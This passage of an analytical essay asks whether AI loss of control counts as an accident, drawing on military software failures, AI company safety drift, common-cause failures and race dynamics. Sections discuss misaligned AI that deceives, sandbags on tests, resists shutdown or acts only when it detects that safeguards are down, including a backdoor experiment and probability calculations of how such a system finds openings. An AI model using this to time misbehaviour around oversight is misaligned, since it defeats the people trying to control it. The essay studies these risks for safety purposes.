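The second case is the Patriot missile system in 2003. Ding adds an incident in which an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot battery that had locked on to his aircraft. Army researchers set out to study how alert the Patriot's operators were, but ended up putting much of the blame on flawed ideas from the start of the design. Ding accepts that normal accident theory fits the F/A-18 shootdown, which may have involved false tracks from radars operating close together, better than it fits the others.

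The third case is the collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with an oil tanker near Singapore on 21 August 2017. The destroyer turned suddenly into the tanker's path, and ten sailors died. About an hour earlier, the commanding officer had put the navigation system into backup mode, which removed some safeguards and let crew in different parts of the ship take over the steering. The crew then became confused about which station controlled which propeller. The steering had touch screens instead of mechanical throttles, and the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that this design made the crew's errors more likely. The Navy had not consulted its own experts on how people use equipment. When it surveyed crews after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

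Both older theories explain part of the McCain accident. Normal accident theory fits the needlessly complex system and the crowded strait, while high-reliability theory fits the exhausted and badly trained crew. But high-reliability theorists also value experienced staff who work around official procedures, and here a workaround, the use of backup mode, increased the danger. The commanding officer had got used to that mode partly because some automatic functions were hard to understand.

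For contrast, Ding examines the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when the US Air Force planned flights for more than 120,000 people with software from its own development unit, Kessel Run. The unit built its tools in short cycles with constant user feedback. When the planning tool began to fail because there were so many flights, the team fixed it within 12 hours while talking to its users.

The evidence about individual faults is strong because many were on record before the accidents. For example, government auditors had finished interviewing people about poor testing of Aegis months before the Vincennes fired. The evidence that the waterfall model causes accidents is weaker. It was the usual way to develop military software, so most accidents would involve it whether or not it caused them, and Ding does not compare these systems with waterfall-built systems that stayed safe. Kabul is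 a single 17-day mission, and Ding acknowledges that a software failure there would have had milder consequences than in the other cases.

Ding claims only that military AI, being software, may inherit the old faults and add new ones unless procurement changes. But the theory is also useful for thinking about loss of control, because it places the decisive moment in development rather than operation. Misalignment also starts in development, during training. The difference is that users noticed most of the faults Ding describes, or would have noticed them if asked.

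### Drift inside AI companies

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, turn from military contractors to the companies that build the most advanced AI. They take the phrase "normalization of deviance" from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster. Deviance becomes normal when people repeatedly depart from a safety standard, nothing bad happens, and they come to regard the departure as acceptable. Nobody has to be reckless or knowingly gamble for this to happen. NASA's engineers had seen damage to the shuttle's booster seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Eventually those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe.

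Barkett and colleagues find four mechanisms in the history of Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, and argue that all four now operate at AI companies:

- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. AI companies compete to release models first, and the rivalry between the United States and China adds to the pressure.
- Past success creates false assurance. When a model passes its tests and its release goes smoothly, people take this as proof that both the model and the tests are sound.
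- Divisions within an organization keep safety information from those who could act on it. An AI company's safety researchers may have little influence over decisions to release a model.
- Outside oversight loses its independence. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee, and AI companies largely write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies.

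This theory differs from Perrow's because it locates the danger in the organization, which could drift this way even while running a quite simple system. Barkett and colleagues argue that the operators at Three Mile Island were unprepared for the larger problem because they were used to handling small ones informally. They present this reading as a complement to Perrow's.

The historical cases support the mechanisms, but the evidence about AI companies is thinner. It includes the public resignations of safety researchers, changes in company safety policies, and the OpenAI intrusion of July 2026. Barkett and colleagues admit that these facts are also consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions, and that conclusive evidence would come only after a disaster. Because they chose cases that had ended badly and left good records, the cases can show how drift works but not how often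 it leads to catastrophe. They also concede that AI companies are far more aware of their own risks than NASA or Boeing were, though they doubt that awareness is enough.

Barkett and colleagues suggest that researchers could tell drift from learning by tracking successive versions of the companies' safety policies and comparing the dates of changes with outside events. The changes should follow new findings about safety if companies are learning, and moves by competitors if they are drifting. They leave this test to future work, so for now their argument is a hypothesis with good precedents.

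### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson's engineering method, STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control and does not claim that accidents are inevitable. A controller, which may be a person or a program, gives commands to a process, receives feedback, and relies on a picture of the process's state. An accident happens when the controller gives a dangerous command, fails to give a necessary one, gives a command at the wrong time, or stops one too soon or too late. In STPA, the analysis method that goes with STAMP, engineers go through every command in a system and look for reasons each of these errors might occur.

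At Three Mile Island, a misleading valve light helped mislead the operators about the state of the reactor. Similarly, an engineer might leave an AI agent running because its activity log was inaccurate. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies STAMP to AI because STAMP already describes accidents as losses of control.

This approach is useful because engineers can apply it before anything has gone wrong and can include companies and regulators in the analysis as well as machines. But it drops the third premise, so calling loss of control an accident in this sense means only that control failed somewhere, and someone still has to find out why.

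### The false report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes what looks like a real military AI accident. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off. Officials then checked the intelligence more closely, found that it was wrong, and called off the operation.

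The mistake began with an analyst at Special Operations Command who asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which apparently made them look like ordinary, reliable work.

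These details all come from CNN, which relied on four people familiar with the episode. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. A defence official later told the Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operations (Ornedo, 2026, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

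In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, a commentary for The Intercept, Biddle (2026) argues that the technology industry is preoccupied with imaginary disasters and has neglected a real one. Biddle stresses that humans were directly supervising the AI system when it misled them, and suggests that the incident could have led to human extinction. Extinction would have required several further steps, including a Chinese military response and escalation to nuclear weapons. Ding notes that scholars still debate whether wars can start by accident.

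The episode partly supports the accident description. Nobody intended the error, and the format of the report hid where the information had come from. It also resembles the false warning about Tampa in 1962. But it is not a clear example of a normal accident, because the chatbot made one mistake that the usual checks did not catch in time. That is closer to a single component failing than to an unusual combination of faults. The system was also not very tightly coupled, since officials still had time to look again after the aircraft had taken off.

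The case probably fits Ding and Barkett's view better than Perrow's. Ornedo quotes one of CNN's sources as saying that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." Schuler notes that the Pentagon had announced a strategy in January to speed up its use of AI, while different parts of the military used different tools and had no single standard for checking the results.

The episode is even harder to call a loss of control. The chatbot answered a question and drafted a report, as the analyst had asked. People decided to send the aircraft and then stopped the operation. The episode is good evidence that unreliable AI can increase the risk of war, but almost no evidence that humans might be unable to stop an AI system.

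### What the accident description gets right

The accident description is most convincing on the weakness of human supervision. The Patriot that shot down the Tornado could fire only with a person's approval, and a person approved the shot. Scharre cites an Army investigation that criticized the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question", and Ding cites a British inquiry that found the crew had about a minute to decide. A rule that a person must approve each action therefore guarantees little if that person has neither the time nor the information to disagree. People can lose effective control this way even if the machine is simple and has no misaligned goal, so the accident description fits what Stix and colleagues call a "pure malfunction" well.

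Describing loss of control as an accident also draws attention to a danger that grows with the number of copies in use. Scharre observes that people vary, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. But if one autonomous weapon has a fault that makes it attack friendly forces, every other weapon of that type may have it too, and they could all fail at once. The same reasoning applies to an AI model that runs in many places, where a shared fault would defeat a safety plan that used copies of the model to check each other.

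Finally, describing loss of control as an accident draws attention to the time between a failure and its correction, which designers can change. After each Patriot shootdown, people quickly regained control and stopped the system from firing again. Scharre argues that a fully autonomous version, with nobody able to observe or halt it, could have shot down many more friendly aircraft.

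## Where the accident description breaks down

The accident description works best for machines without aims, such as a Patriot battery that misclassifies a radar track. It is harder to apply to an AI agent that training has left with a goal its developers never intended, and that can choose its actions by their likely results, including how its supervisors will react. A valve sticks whether or not the backups are working. Engineers can learn from the failure, the harm ends, and nobody wanted it to happen. It is doubtful how much of this holds for the agent.

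### Safeguards that share a weakness

No known method makes an AI system reliably safe on its own, so developers combine several and count on one to catch what another misses. Engineers call this defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that nuclear safety depends on it and that OpenAI lists it as a core principle of its safety work.

Adding barriers reduces risk sharply if their failures are independent. If four barriers stand between a fault and a disaster, and each fails one time in ten, all four fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or once in 10,000 occasions. Dung and Mai give the example of ten such barriers, which would fail together once in ten billion occasions. But if the ten always failed under the same conditions, they would fail together one time in ten, and nine of them would add no protection.

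Real barriers fall between these extremes, because some of their failures come from common-mode errors like the one Sagan identified at Thule. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) gives the example of the Surry nuclear plant in Virginia, which had three backup water pumps. Two ran on electric motors and one on a steam turbine, so losing one power source would not stop all three, but analysts realized that steam collecting in the pumps could. Most of the plant risk studies completed shortly before 1992 found that common causes contributed significantly to the risk of core damage. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts still model common causes as important contributors.

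Suppose each of four barriers fails on one occasion in ten, and a tenth of each barrier's failures come from one shared cause. The IAEA suggests this proportion as a "presumably conservative" first estimate. The shared cause then disables all four barriers on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of occasions. Each barrier also fails separately with probability 0.09, but the chance of four separate failures together is only 0.09^4, or about 0.00007. The barriers therefore fail together about once in 100 occasions, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A fifth barrier with the same weakness would hardly change this, but cutting the shared portion from a tenth to a hundredth would reduce the rate to about once in 900.

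Separately written programs also tend to fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to write, defend and test software, describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared programs that different people had written from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Nogueira and colleagues later found the same pattern in programs written by twelve AI models across 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the failures were independent.

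Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in seven methods of aligning AI systems. Three of these need few extra resources and fit easily into current practice: training on people's ratings, training on another AI system's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger system. Dung and Mai consider seven general conditions, five of which could defeat all three methods. These five include a sudden jump in ability, an early tendency to fake good behaviour, and tasks where judging an answer is no easier than producing one.

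Other methods fail in different ways. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a system that is faking. Representation engineering reads and adjusts a model's internal activity, so it does not depend on anyone judging the model's answers. Dung and Mai think the two methods together might prevent nearly all the failures on their list. They reached these verdicts by argument rather than experiment and call them highly exploratory. In 2025 they knew of no leading general-purpose system trained with debate.

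The accident description can account for all of this, because Sagan's version already includes shared weaknesses and engineers have established ways of looking for them. Their main remedy is to use different kinds of barriers. The IAEA generally treats fully diverse components as safe from common-cause failures, though it warns that different machines may contain identical small parts.

### Chance and search

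The calculation changes if the source of the danger can tell when the barriers are down. Suppose the condition of the same four independent barriers is set anew on each of 10,000 occasions. On each occasion, the chance that all four are down, leaving an open path to disaster, is 0.0001.

If the barriers have an independent 0.0001 probability of leaving an open path on each of 10,000 occasions, a random fault that strikes on ten of them meets an open path with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10, or about 0.001. A system that recognizes an open path and acts only then can use an opening on any of the 10,000 occasions. With the same barriers, the probability that it finds at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 0.63.

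| | Chance of an open path on one occasion | Random fault on 10 of 10,000 occasions | System that acts only on an open path, over 10,000 occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent barriers | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.63 |
| A tenth of failures shared | 0.01 | 0.10 | Almost 1 |

An engineer might estimate the chance of a disaster by multiplying the chance of a fault by the chance that the barriers are down. This is correct only if the two are unrelated. An AI system that waits until the barriers are down to misbehave makes them related, even if the barriers are independent of each other. Its record is also misleading, because it does nothing wrong whenever the barriers are up.

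A defender of the accident description can fairly object that the figure of 0.63 depends on the system always judging correctly whether a path is open. If it mistakes a closed path for an open one once in 1,000 occasions, false openings outnumber real ones by about ten to one. If people also shut it down after its first failed attempt, that first attempt has to succeed, and the chance of that is only about 0.09. If the system makes this mistake once in 100 occasions, the chance falls to about 0.01.

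The figure of 0.63 also depends on the barriers' condition changing between occasions. If it never changed, 10,000 occasions would be no more likely to include an opening than a single occasion, and the chance of disaster would be 0.0001 for both the system and the random fault.

These limits are real, and developers can try to build on them by making openings harder to recognize and failed attempts easier to notice. But even 0.01 is ten times the risk from the random fault. The objection also departs in part from the accident description, because it relies on what the system can detect and how it will respond. Bank managers consider the same things about dishonest employees, whereas a valve's failure can be analyzed without them.

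### Lessons that may not carry over

High-reliability theory depends on people learning from small failures how to prevent large ones, which works if both have the same causes. Similarly, successful tests help people predict how a machine will perform only if the tests resemble the occasions that matter. A machine that has passed 3,000 trials without failing probably has a failure rate below one in 1,000 under similar conditions, because a machine with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing them all.

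*Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an advanced AI system that turned against its developers could really succeed. Developers can run as many trials as they like on safe inputs, where it could not succeed, but if a system fails a trial on a dangerous input, the failure may itself be the disaster. They therefore have to infer how the system will behave on dangerous inputs from how it behaves on safe ones.

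One obstacle to this inference is that each system may be much more capable than the last. Dung and Mai note that training on people's ratings stops working once people cannot tell whether an answer is right. After a large jump in ability, the current generation of AI may also be too weak to supervise the next. Neither problem involves deception, and both resemble the case of the coin-collecting agent.

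Deception would be a more serious obstacle. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately planted a "backdoor" in a model, making it misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in its instructions. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the backdoor. The experiment shows that a system can behave well in tests while the problem remains, though not that training produces such behaviour without such intervention.

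Correcting a fault can even make it harder to see. Dung and Mai worry that training a system using signs of dishonesty in its internal activity may make it better at deceiving rather than honest. Developers would see fewer incidents whether the training had worked or had only taught the system to hide its deception.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about this inference. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) criticizes a central argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and argues that AI systems with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. If that is right, developers need obedience to carry over from safe inputs to dangerous ones. This is a narrower task than reproducing human values in a machine, though developers still cannot check whether they have succeeded by simple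 trial and error.

Ordinary industries also have trouble applying lessons from past accidents. The instructions that followed Three Mile Island proved dangerous at another plant. Some lessons, such as who should have the authority to halt a training run, also depend little on the particular system. AI systems therefore differ from other hazardous technology only in degree if they are just becoming more capable, but they differ in kind if a system behaves well in tests because it recognizes them as tests.

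### When the damage stops

Most accidents end on their own, which limits the total harm. A fire uses up its fuel, and even the unreachable weapon that Scharre imagined eventually runs out of ammunition. If the damage halves each day, the total never exceeds twice the first day's damage. If it stays steady, the total after 30 days is 30 times the first day's. If it doubles daily and nothing limits it, the total after 30 days is more than a billion times the first day's.

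An AI system with the wrong goal may have no natural stopping point, because many goals are never complete. It may also react to attempts to repair it, whereas a fire does not change direction because firefighters have arrived. In 2025, Dung and Mai thought it was not yet clear whether current training methods would produce systems that resist being shut down. They recommend keeping other training methods in reserve in case such resistance becomes a major problem.

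But some accidents do not end by themselves either. In April 1979, poor maintenance and a procedural error at a Soviet military research facility in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, killing at least 66 people. The outbreak ended because anthrax rarely passes from one person to another. If the germ had been highly contagious, it might have kept spreading for years, and the leak would still have been an accident. Germs can even evolve resistance to drugs.

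Persistence is therefore the weakest reason for rejecting the accident description. A stronger reason is that a capable AI system, unlike a germ, could prepare for a countermeasure before anyone tried it. Drug resistance spreads among germs only after the drug has begun killing those that lack it.

### Whether anybody meant it

When an AI system has pursued a goal of its own, investigators who want to know whether anybody meant the outcome to happen have to decide whether "anybody" includes the system. They don't have to decide this when a valve sticks, because they need to ask only about the people involved.

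In the discussion that followed David Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the researcher Steven Byrnes proposed using "accident" for any bad outcome that results when an AI system does things its designers never wanted. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction.) Byrnes's definition is clear. He explained that newcomers often assume that talk of AI killing everyone must refer to somebody who wants that to happen, and he needed a word for the other possibility.

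The definition also puts a system that works to escape supervision in the same category as a stuck valve. People do not usually classify a person's actions this way. A bank's managers do not intend for a clerk to steal, but they would not report the theft as an accident.

The comparison with a clerk requires only a difference in behaviour that people can observe, even if, as some object, a clerk has intentions and a machine does not. If engineers block one route and the system takes another to the same result, its actions depend on that result, unlike the behaviour of a stuck valve.

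A better reply is that training produced the system's goal by mistake, so the accident happened during training and everything afterwards is a consequence. This fits Ding's argument that the decisive errors in military software occur years before it enters service, and it seems right about where the goal comes from. But it does not make the later events any more like an accident for the people who have to deal with them, because the system responds to what they do. Knowing that its goal arose by mistake does not help them predict its next step.

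It is also hard to say what the humans intended. Byrnes imagines two countries at war that each tell their AI systems to win, and the fighting between the systems kills everyone. Byrnes counts this as neither an accident nor misuse, because the systems did what the generals asked. Krueger finds it odd to say that the designers intended such an outcome, and suggests thinking of intentions as incomplete specifications.

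### Known dangers and the word "accident"

Krueger's main objection concerns the developers. Writers on AI safety often divide the risks into accidents and misuse. Krueger argues that "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable when the risk was painfully obvious, and that "misuse" suggests a villain when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger expects fairly ordinary, somewhat selfish people to accept a risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. Krueger adds that a known side effect is a result of negligence or recklessness, not an accident. In law, a negligent person should have noticed the danger, while a reckless person noticed it and went ahead.

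Some developers have noticed the risk. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could take over the internet in 6 to 12 months and called for companies and countries to cooperate on the pace of development.

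Franzen does not share these fears and worries more about people using AI to hurt each other. But Krueger's argument does not depend on Hubinger's figure being correct. People who believe such a figure and continue developing AI cannot later call the result unforeseen. They may still have reasons to continue, such as a belief that less careful rivals would take their place.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied to Krueger that people often do assign blame for accidents involving technology. They call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Byrnes similarly noted that the presidential commission on Three Mile Island had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame. Krueger prefers to call most of the danger structural risk, meaning risk that comes from the incentives and environment actors face rather than from one actor's malice or error. Shah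 thought this term was more likely than "accident" to excuse people, because it suggests that no particular person or organization was in the wrong.

Krueger granted that Shah had a good point about how the words sound, but argued that talk of accidents leads people to think that developers just need to be more careful, when incentives push them towards less caution. Another participant, Olivier Coutu, reported that road safety specialists are abandoning the word "accident" because it suggests that nobody is to blame. Rob Bensinger saw a drawback in alternatives such as "recklessness", because AI researchers who do not feel reckless may conclude that the warning is not for them.

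Shah seems to be right about how engineers use the word "accident". One participant recalled that Leveson defines it as roughly an "unplanned and undesired loss", which applies whether or not anyone is to blame. Almost any loss of control would qualify. Perrow's normal accidents are a much smaller group because he excludes disasters that people could have avoided. If developers foresaw a loss of control and accepted the risk, it could be an accident in Leveson's sense but hardly in Perrow's. So a writer who uses Leveson's broad definition to call loss of control an accident cannot cite Perrow to show that it is inevitable.

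Krueger's stronger point is that choosing between only two words leaves things out. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the nuclear policy specialist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) names nuclear and AI safety as one of three neglected aspects of the popular comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Another is command and control, where she compares a US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, with the heads of AI companies, who decide whether to release a model. A nuclear launch causes harm directly, but Gibbons writes that the harm from AI comes "downstream when individuals use deployed models for malicious ends at scale".

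This describes misuse well, but not the intrusions by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, which happened before any release and without a malicious user. The difference also affects how people classify a future disaster. Gibbons lists taking over the entire internet among the things that ill-intentioned people might do with AI, whereas in Amodei's warning, as Franzen reports it, the AI itself takes it over.

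The debate about blame leaves open whether an AI system has a goal of its own, because a careful company may train a system with the wrong goal and a reckless one may suffer a simple malfunction.

### Which losses of control are accidents

Many of the security dangers from AI are still accidents by any reasonable definition. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current systems could help trigger a nuclear war by amplifying leaders' blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming them with information in a crisis. Their argument doesn't require any AI system to have goals that conflict with its users' goals. If such a war began, the literature on false alarms and hurried decisions would be the right place to look for an explanation.

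Among losses of control proper, the dividing line is whether the system's behaviour depends on the safeguards. Having the wrong goal is not enough to put a system on the far side of it:

| Kind of loss of control | Does the failure depend on the state of the safeguards? | Do lessons from small failures carry over? | Is it an accident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction with no goal behind it | No | Mostly | Yes |
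| Wrong goal, pursued without regard to safeguards | No | Partly, and less after a jump in ability | Yes, though the cause lies in training |
| Wrong goal, pursued in a way that takes account of safeguards | Yes | Doubtful | Only in how the goal arose |

The coin-collecting agent belongs in the middle row. It would have gone to the coin's old position whether or not anyone was watching, so ordinary testing could reveal the fault and an ordinary barrier could contain it. Much of the misalignment researchers have documented is probably of this kind, and the accident description fits it well if it includes training errors.

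A system can belong in the bottom row without being superintelligent. Even a system of modest ability can take account of a safeguard it has learned to recognize, though it may ignore all the others. The same system could therefore belong in the middle row on one task and the bottom row on another, and it could move down as its abilities grow.

Investigators may also find it hard to tell these cases apart after a single incident. A system that misjudged a chance to escape control and failed may leave much the same evidence as one that malfunctioned. If investigators wrongly assume a malfunction, they will repair the visible fault and restart a system whose goal has not changed.

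## How fear of rivals leads to less safety work

Some people who build advanced AI think it could end in catastrophe, yet they keep building it. Theories of accidents do little to explain this, because these people foresee the danger. The usual explanation is rivalry. A developer that slows down for safety may lose the lead to someone less careful, so it hurries, and its rivals hurry for the same reason. Scholars in security studies are familiar with this kind of argument, because they have long studied how states that fear each other can all end up less safe than they wanted to be.

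### Security dilemmas, arms races and races to the bottom

The political scientist John Herz introduced the term "security dilemma" in 1950 for the predicament of groups that have no common authority to protect them. Each group gathers power in case the others attack, which makes the others less secure and leads them to prepare for the worst too. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines the dilemma in terms of states, where many of the things a state does to become safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, for example, a British navy large enough to protect Britain's shipping could also raid foreign coasts, stop German trade and cut off German colonies, so Germany had reason to fear it whatever Britain intended.

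Jervis compares the problem to two games. In the Stag Hunt, hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them chases a rabbit, the others get nothing. All of them prefer the stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will chase the rabbit. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. If AI development is like a Stag Hunt, developers would take their time once they believed their rivals were doing the same. Trust would not be enough in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a developer that was sure of its rivals' caution would be tempted to use it to get ahead.

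In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's narrow definition of an arms race, which requires military spending in two or more states to grow abnormally fast because of their rivalry. Spending normally grows by 4 or 5 percent a year after inflation, and in an arms race it grows by more than 10 percent. AI did not come close to meeting this standard when Scharre wrote. One estimate put US military research on AI in 2020 at $5 billion, or about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. Scharre also points out that AI is a general technology, more like electricity than a missile. Scharre still thinks military AI puts states in a security dilemma, which does not require any particular level of spending.

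In a race to the bottom, competitors lower a standard, such as wages or taxes, step by step because each fears losing its place if it doesn't. Scharre worries that armed forces might do the same with testing, cutting it short to field AI before their rivals do.

An externality is a cost that a decision imposes on people who had no part in it, such as the harm from a factory's smoke. Suppose that skipping three months of tests raises the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, and that the disaster would cost each of ten countries $100 billion. The expected cost is $10 billion, but only $1 billion of this falls on the country that skips the tests. If a three-month lead is worth $3 billion to that country, it will skip them, although this leaves the ten countries together $7 billion worse off on average.

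| Term | What happens | Does it require fear of attack? | Does safety work suffer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security dilemma | One state's protection makes others less safe, and they respond | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Arms race | Rival states raise military spending abnormally fast | Usually | Not necessarily |
| Race to the bottom | Competitors lower a standard so as not to fall behind | No | Yes, if the standard concerns safety |
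| Race externality | One competitor's haste endangers others, and it ignores this cost | No | Yes |

People often use "AI race" for all four. An argument that refutes one of them may leave the others standing, as Scharre's article illustrates.

### From uncertainty to haste

Fear of rivals begins with uncertainty about their capabilities and intentions. Scharre notes that observers can count ships and missiles but not AI systems. Even a government that knew its rival's present intentions could not be sure they would last, because leaders change and, as Jervis puts it, cannot bind their successors. A state that could not survive a nasty surprise has to act on early and ambiguous signs, while a less vulnerable one can wait. When American officials argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, its opponents thought the United States was far enough ahead to be safe even if the Soviet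 Union took the lead. Its supporters thought a Soviet bomb would make catastrophe almost certain. The two sides disagreed about how vulnerable the country was, and in such cases leaders act on how vulnerable they feel.

Uncertainty matters more because coming second might be intolerable. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state with the only superintelligence might gain a "strategic monopoly", which would leave every other state at its mercy. The quickest way to get there would be to have AI systems do all the research that produces their successors. If this made progress ten times as fast, a decade of development would fit into a year, and a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

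In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson deny that there is any such prize, arguing that knowledge about AI leaks too quickly for a lead to last. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering, and kept quiet about how it worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same kind. Competitors had learned from o1's release that the approach worked, which was the most valuable thing to know. Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads have lasted for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, but these depend on factories and craft knowledge that are hard to copy. They also accept that AI which improves itself is the best case for a lasting lead, though they expect chips and electricity to limit it.

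They may be right about the prize, but leaders only have to believe in it for fear of rivals to reduce safety work. The argument about leaks is more useful as advice to governments than as evidence that governments are not racing.

Haste affects safety because safety work takes time and resources. Scharre's best example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under pressure to stay on schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a condition in which a descending rotor loses lift. In April 2000 an Osprey entered that condition and crashed, killing 19 people. The programme's manager later said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests. The case is good evidence that hurried organizations cut testing, but poor evidence about fear of rivals, since the pressure came from a budget rather than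 a foreign power.

Safety work on AI also takes substantial resources. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI expects the monitoring to have a 20 percent overhead in computing power, the resource AI companies compete hardest to obtain.

### When one state's failure endangers the rest

The harm from one country's failure can spread to others. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, made this point to American defence officials in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security. The United States seeks better technology than its opponents partly to deter them, but Danzig argues that deterrence does nothing about accidents, because nobody intends them. New technology also spreads to other countries, whose safety standards may be lower and less well funded. If a rival released an AI system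 or a germ by mistake, it could become as much a problem for the United States as for other countries. Danzig concludes that pursuing superiority will probably increase the risk of losing control, and that the United States therefore has to help its opponents control their own technology.

Danzig uses "loss of control" to cover accidents, sabotage and unexpected interactions, and applies it to synthetic biology as well as AI. His argument holds for any dangerous invention that spreads, so it fits easily with the view of AI as a tool.

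In a newer and stronger version of the argument, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state racing for dominance threatens all the others whether it succeeds or fails. If it keeps control of a superintelligence, its rivals are at its mercy, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger, including the state itself. Its rivals therefore have reason to stop it in either case. Hendrycks and colleagues use this reasoning to propose a plan that relies partly on threats of mutual sabotage.

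The externality alone cannot explain why a state would take such a risk. In the example of the skipped tests, the country bore only a tenth of the damage, but a state that destroys humanity also destroys itself, so even a completely selfish government should be careful. Hendrycks and colleagues explain why a state might still take the risk with a Cold War slogan, "Better dead than Red". They think officials who see defeat by a rival as unacceptable might tolerate a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control of AI.

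A rough calculation shows how fear of a rival can raise the risk a government should accept, even when the technology is the same. Suppose the government values coming first at 100 and extinction at 0. It has a 50 percent chance of coming first if it is careful and a 90 percent chance if it hurries, but hurrying adds some risk of extinction. Suppose it values a rival's victory at 80, because it expects to live tolerably well afterward. Being careful is then worth 90 on average and hurrying is worth 98 if it doesn't cause extinction, so the government should accept an added risk of up to about 8 percent. If it fears a rival's victory more and values it at only 20, the figures are 60 and 92, and it should accept up to about 35 percent.

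For contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project physicists who worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead because the calculated risk was lower. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Germany had already lost the war by then.

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes the strongest recent case that a race is the source of the danger, but it also covers other sources. Hendrycks and colleagues describe people gradually handing decisions over to AI, and a single person releasing a dangerous system on purpose. They write that if AI research ran itself at full speed, losing control would be "highly likely and the default" even with the best existing safeguards. Fear of a rival explains why a government would start such a process, but they attribute the loss of control itself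 to the weakness of the safeguards.

### The brake that Uber's engineers turned off

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, called this way of thinking the structural perspective. They argued that people who sort AI risks into accidents and misuse look only at the last step before the harm, either the system that failed or the person who abused it. They proposed also looking at the incentives that made that step likely. When an avalanche kills someone, one can ask who set it off, but it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep. If any of a hundred hikers could have set it off, stopping one of them would barely reduce the danger.

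Their main example is a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. The engineers feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

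The case supports the mechanism better than the Osprey does, because comparison with rivals was among the engineers' motives. It also shows how mixed such motives can be, since some of the pressure came from the market and some from inside the company, and it is hard to say whether either would have been enough alone. The engineers already had a brake that would have worked, so their haste did harm only through their decision not to use it. Developers of advanced AI may not have an equally effective safeguard available.

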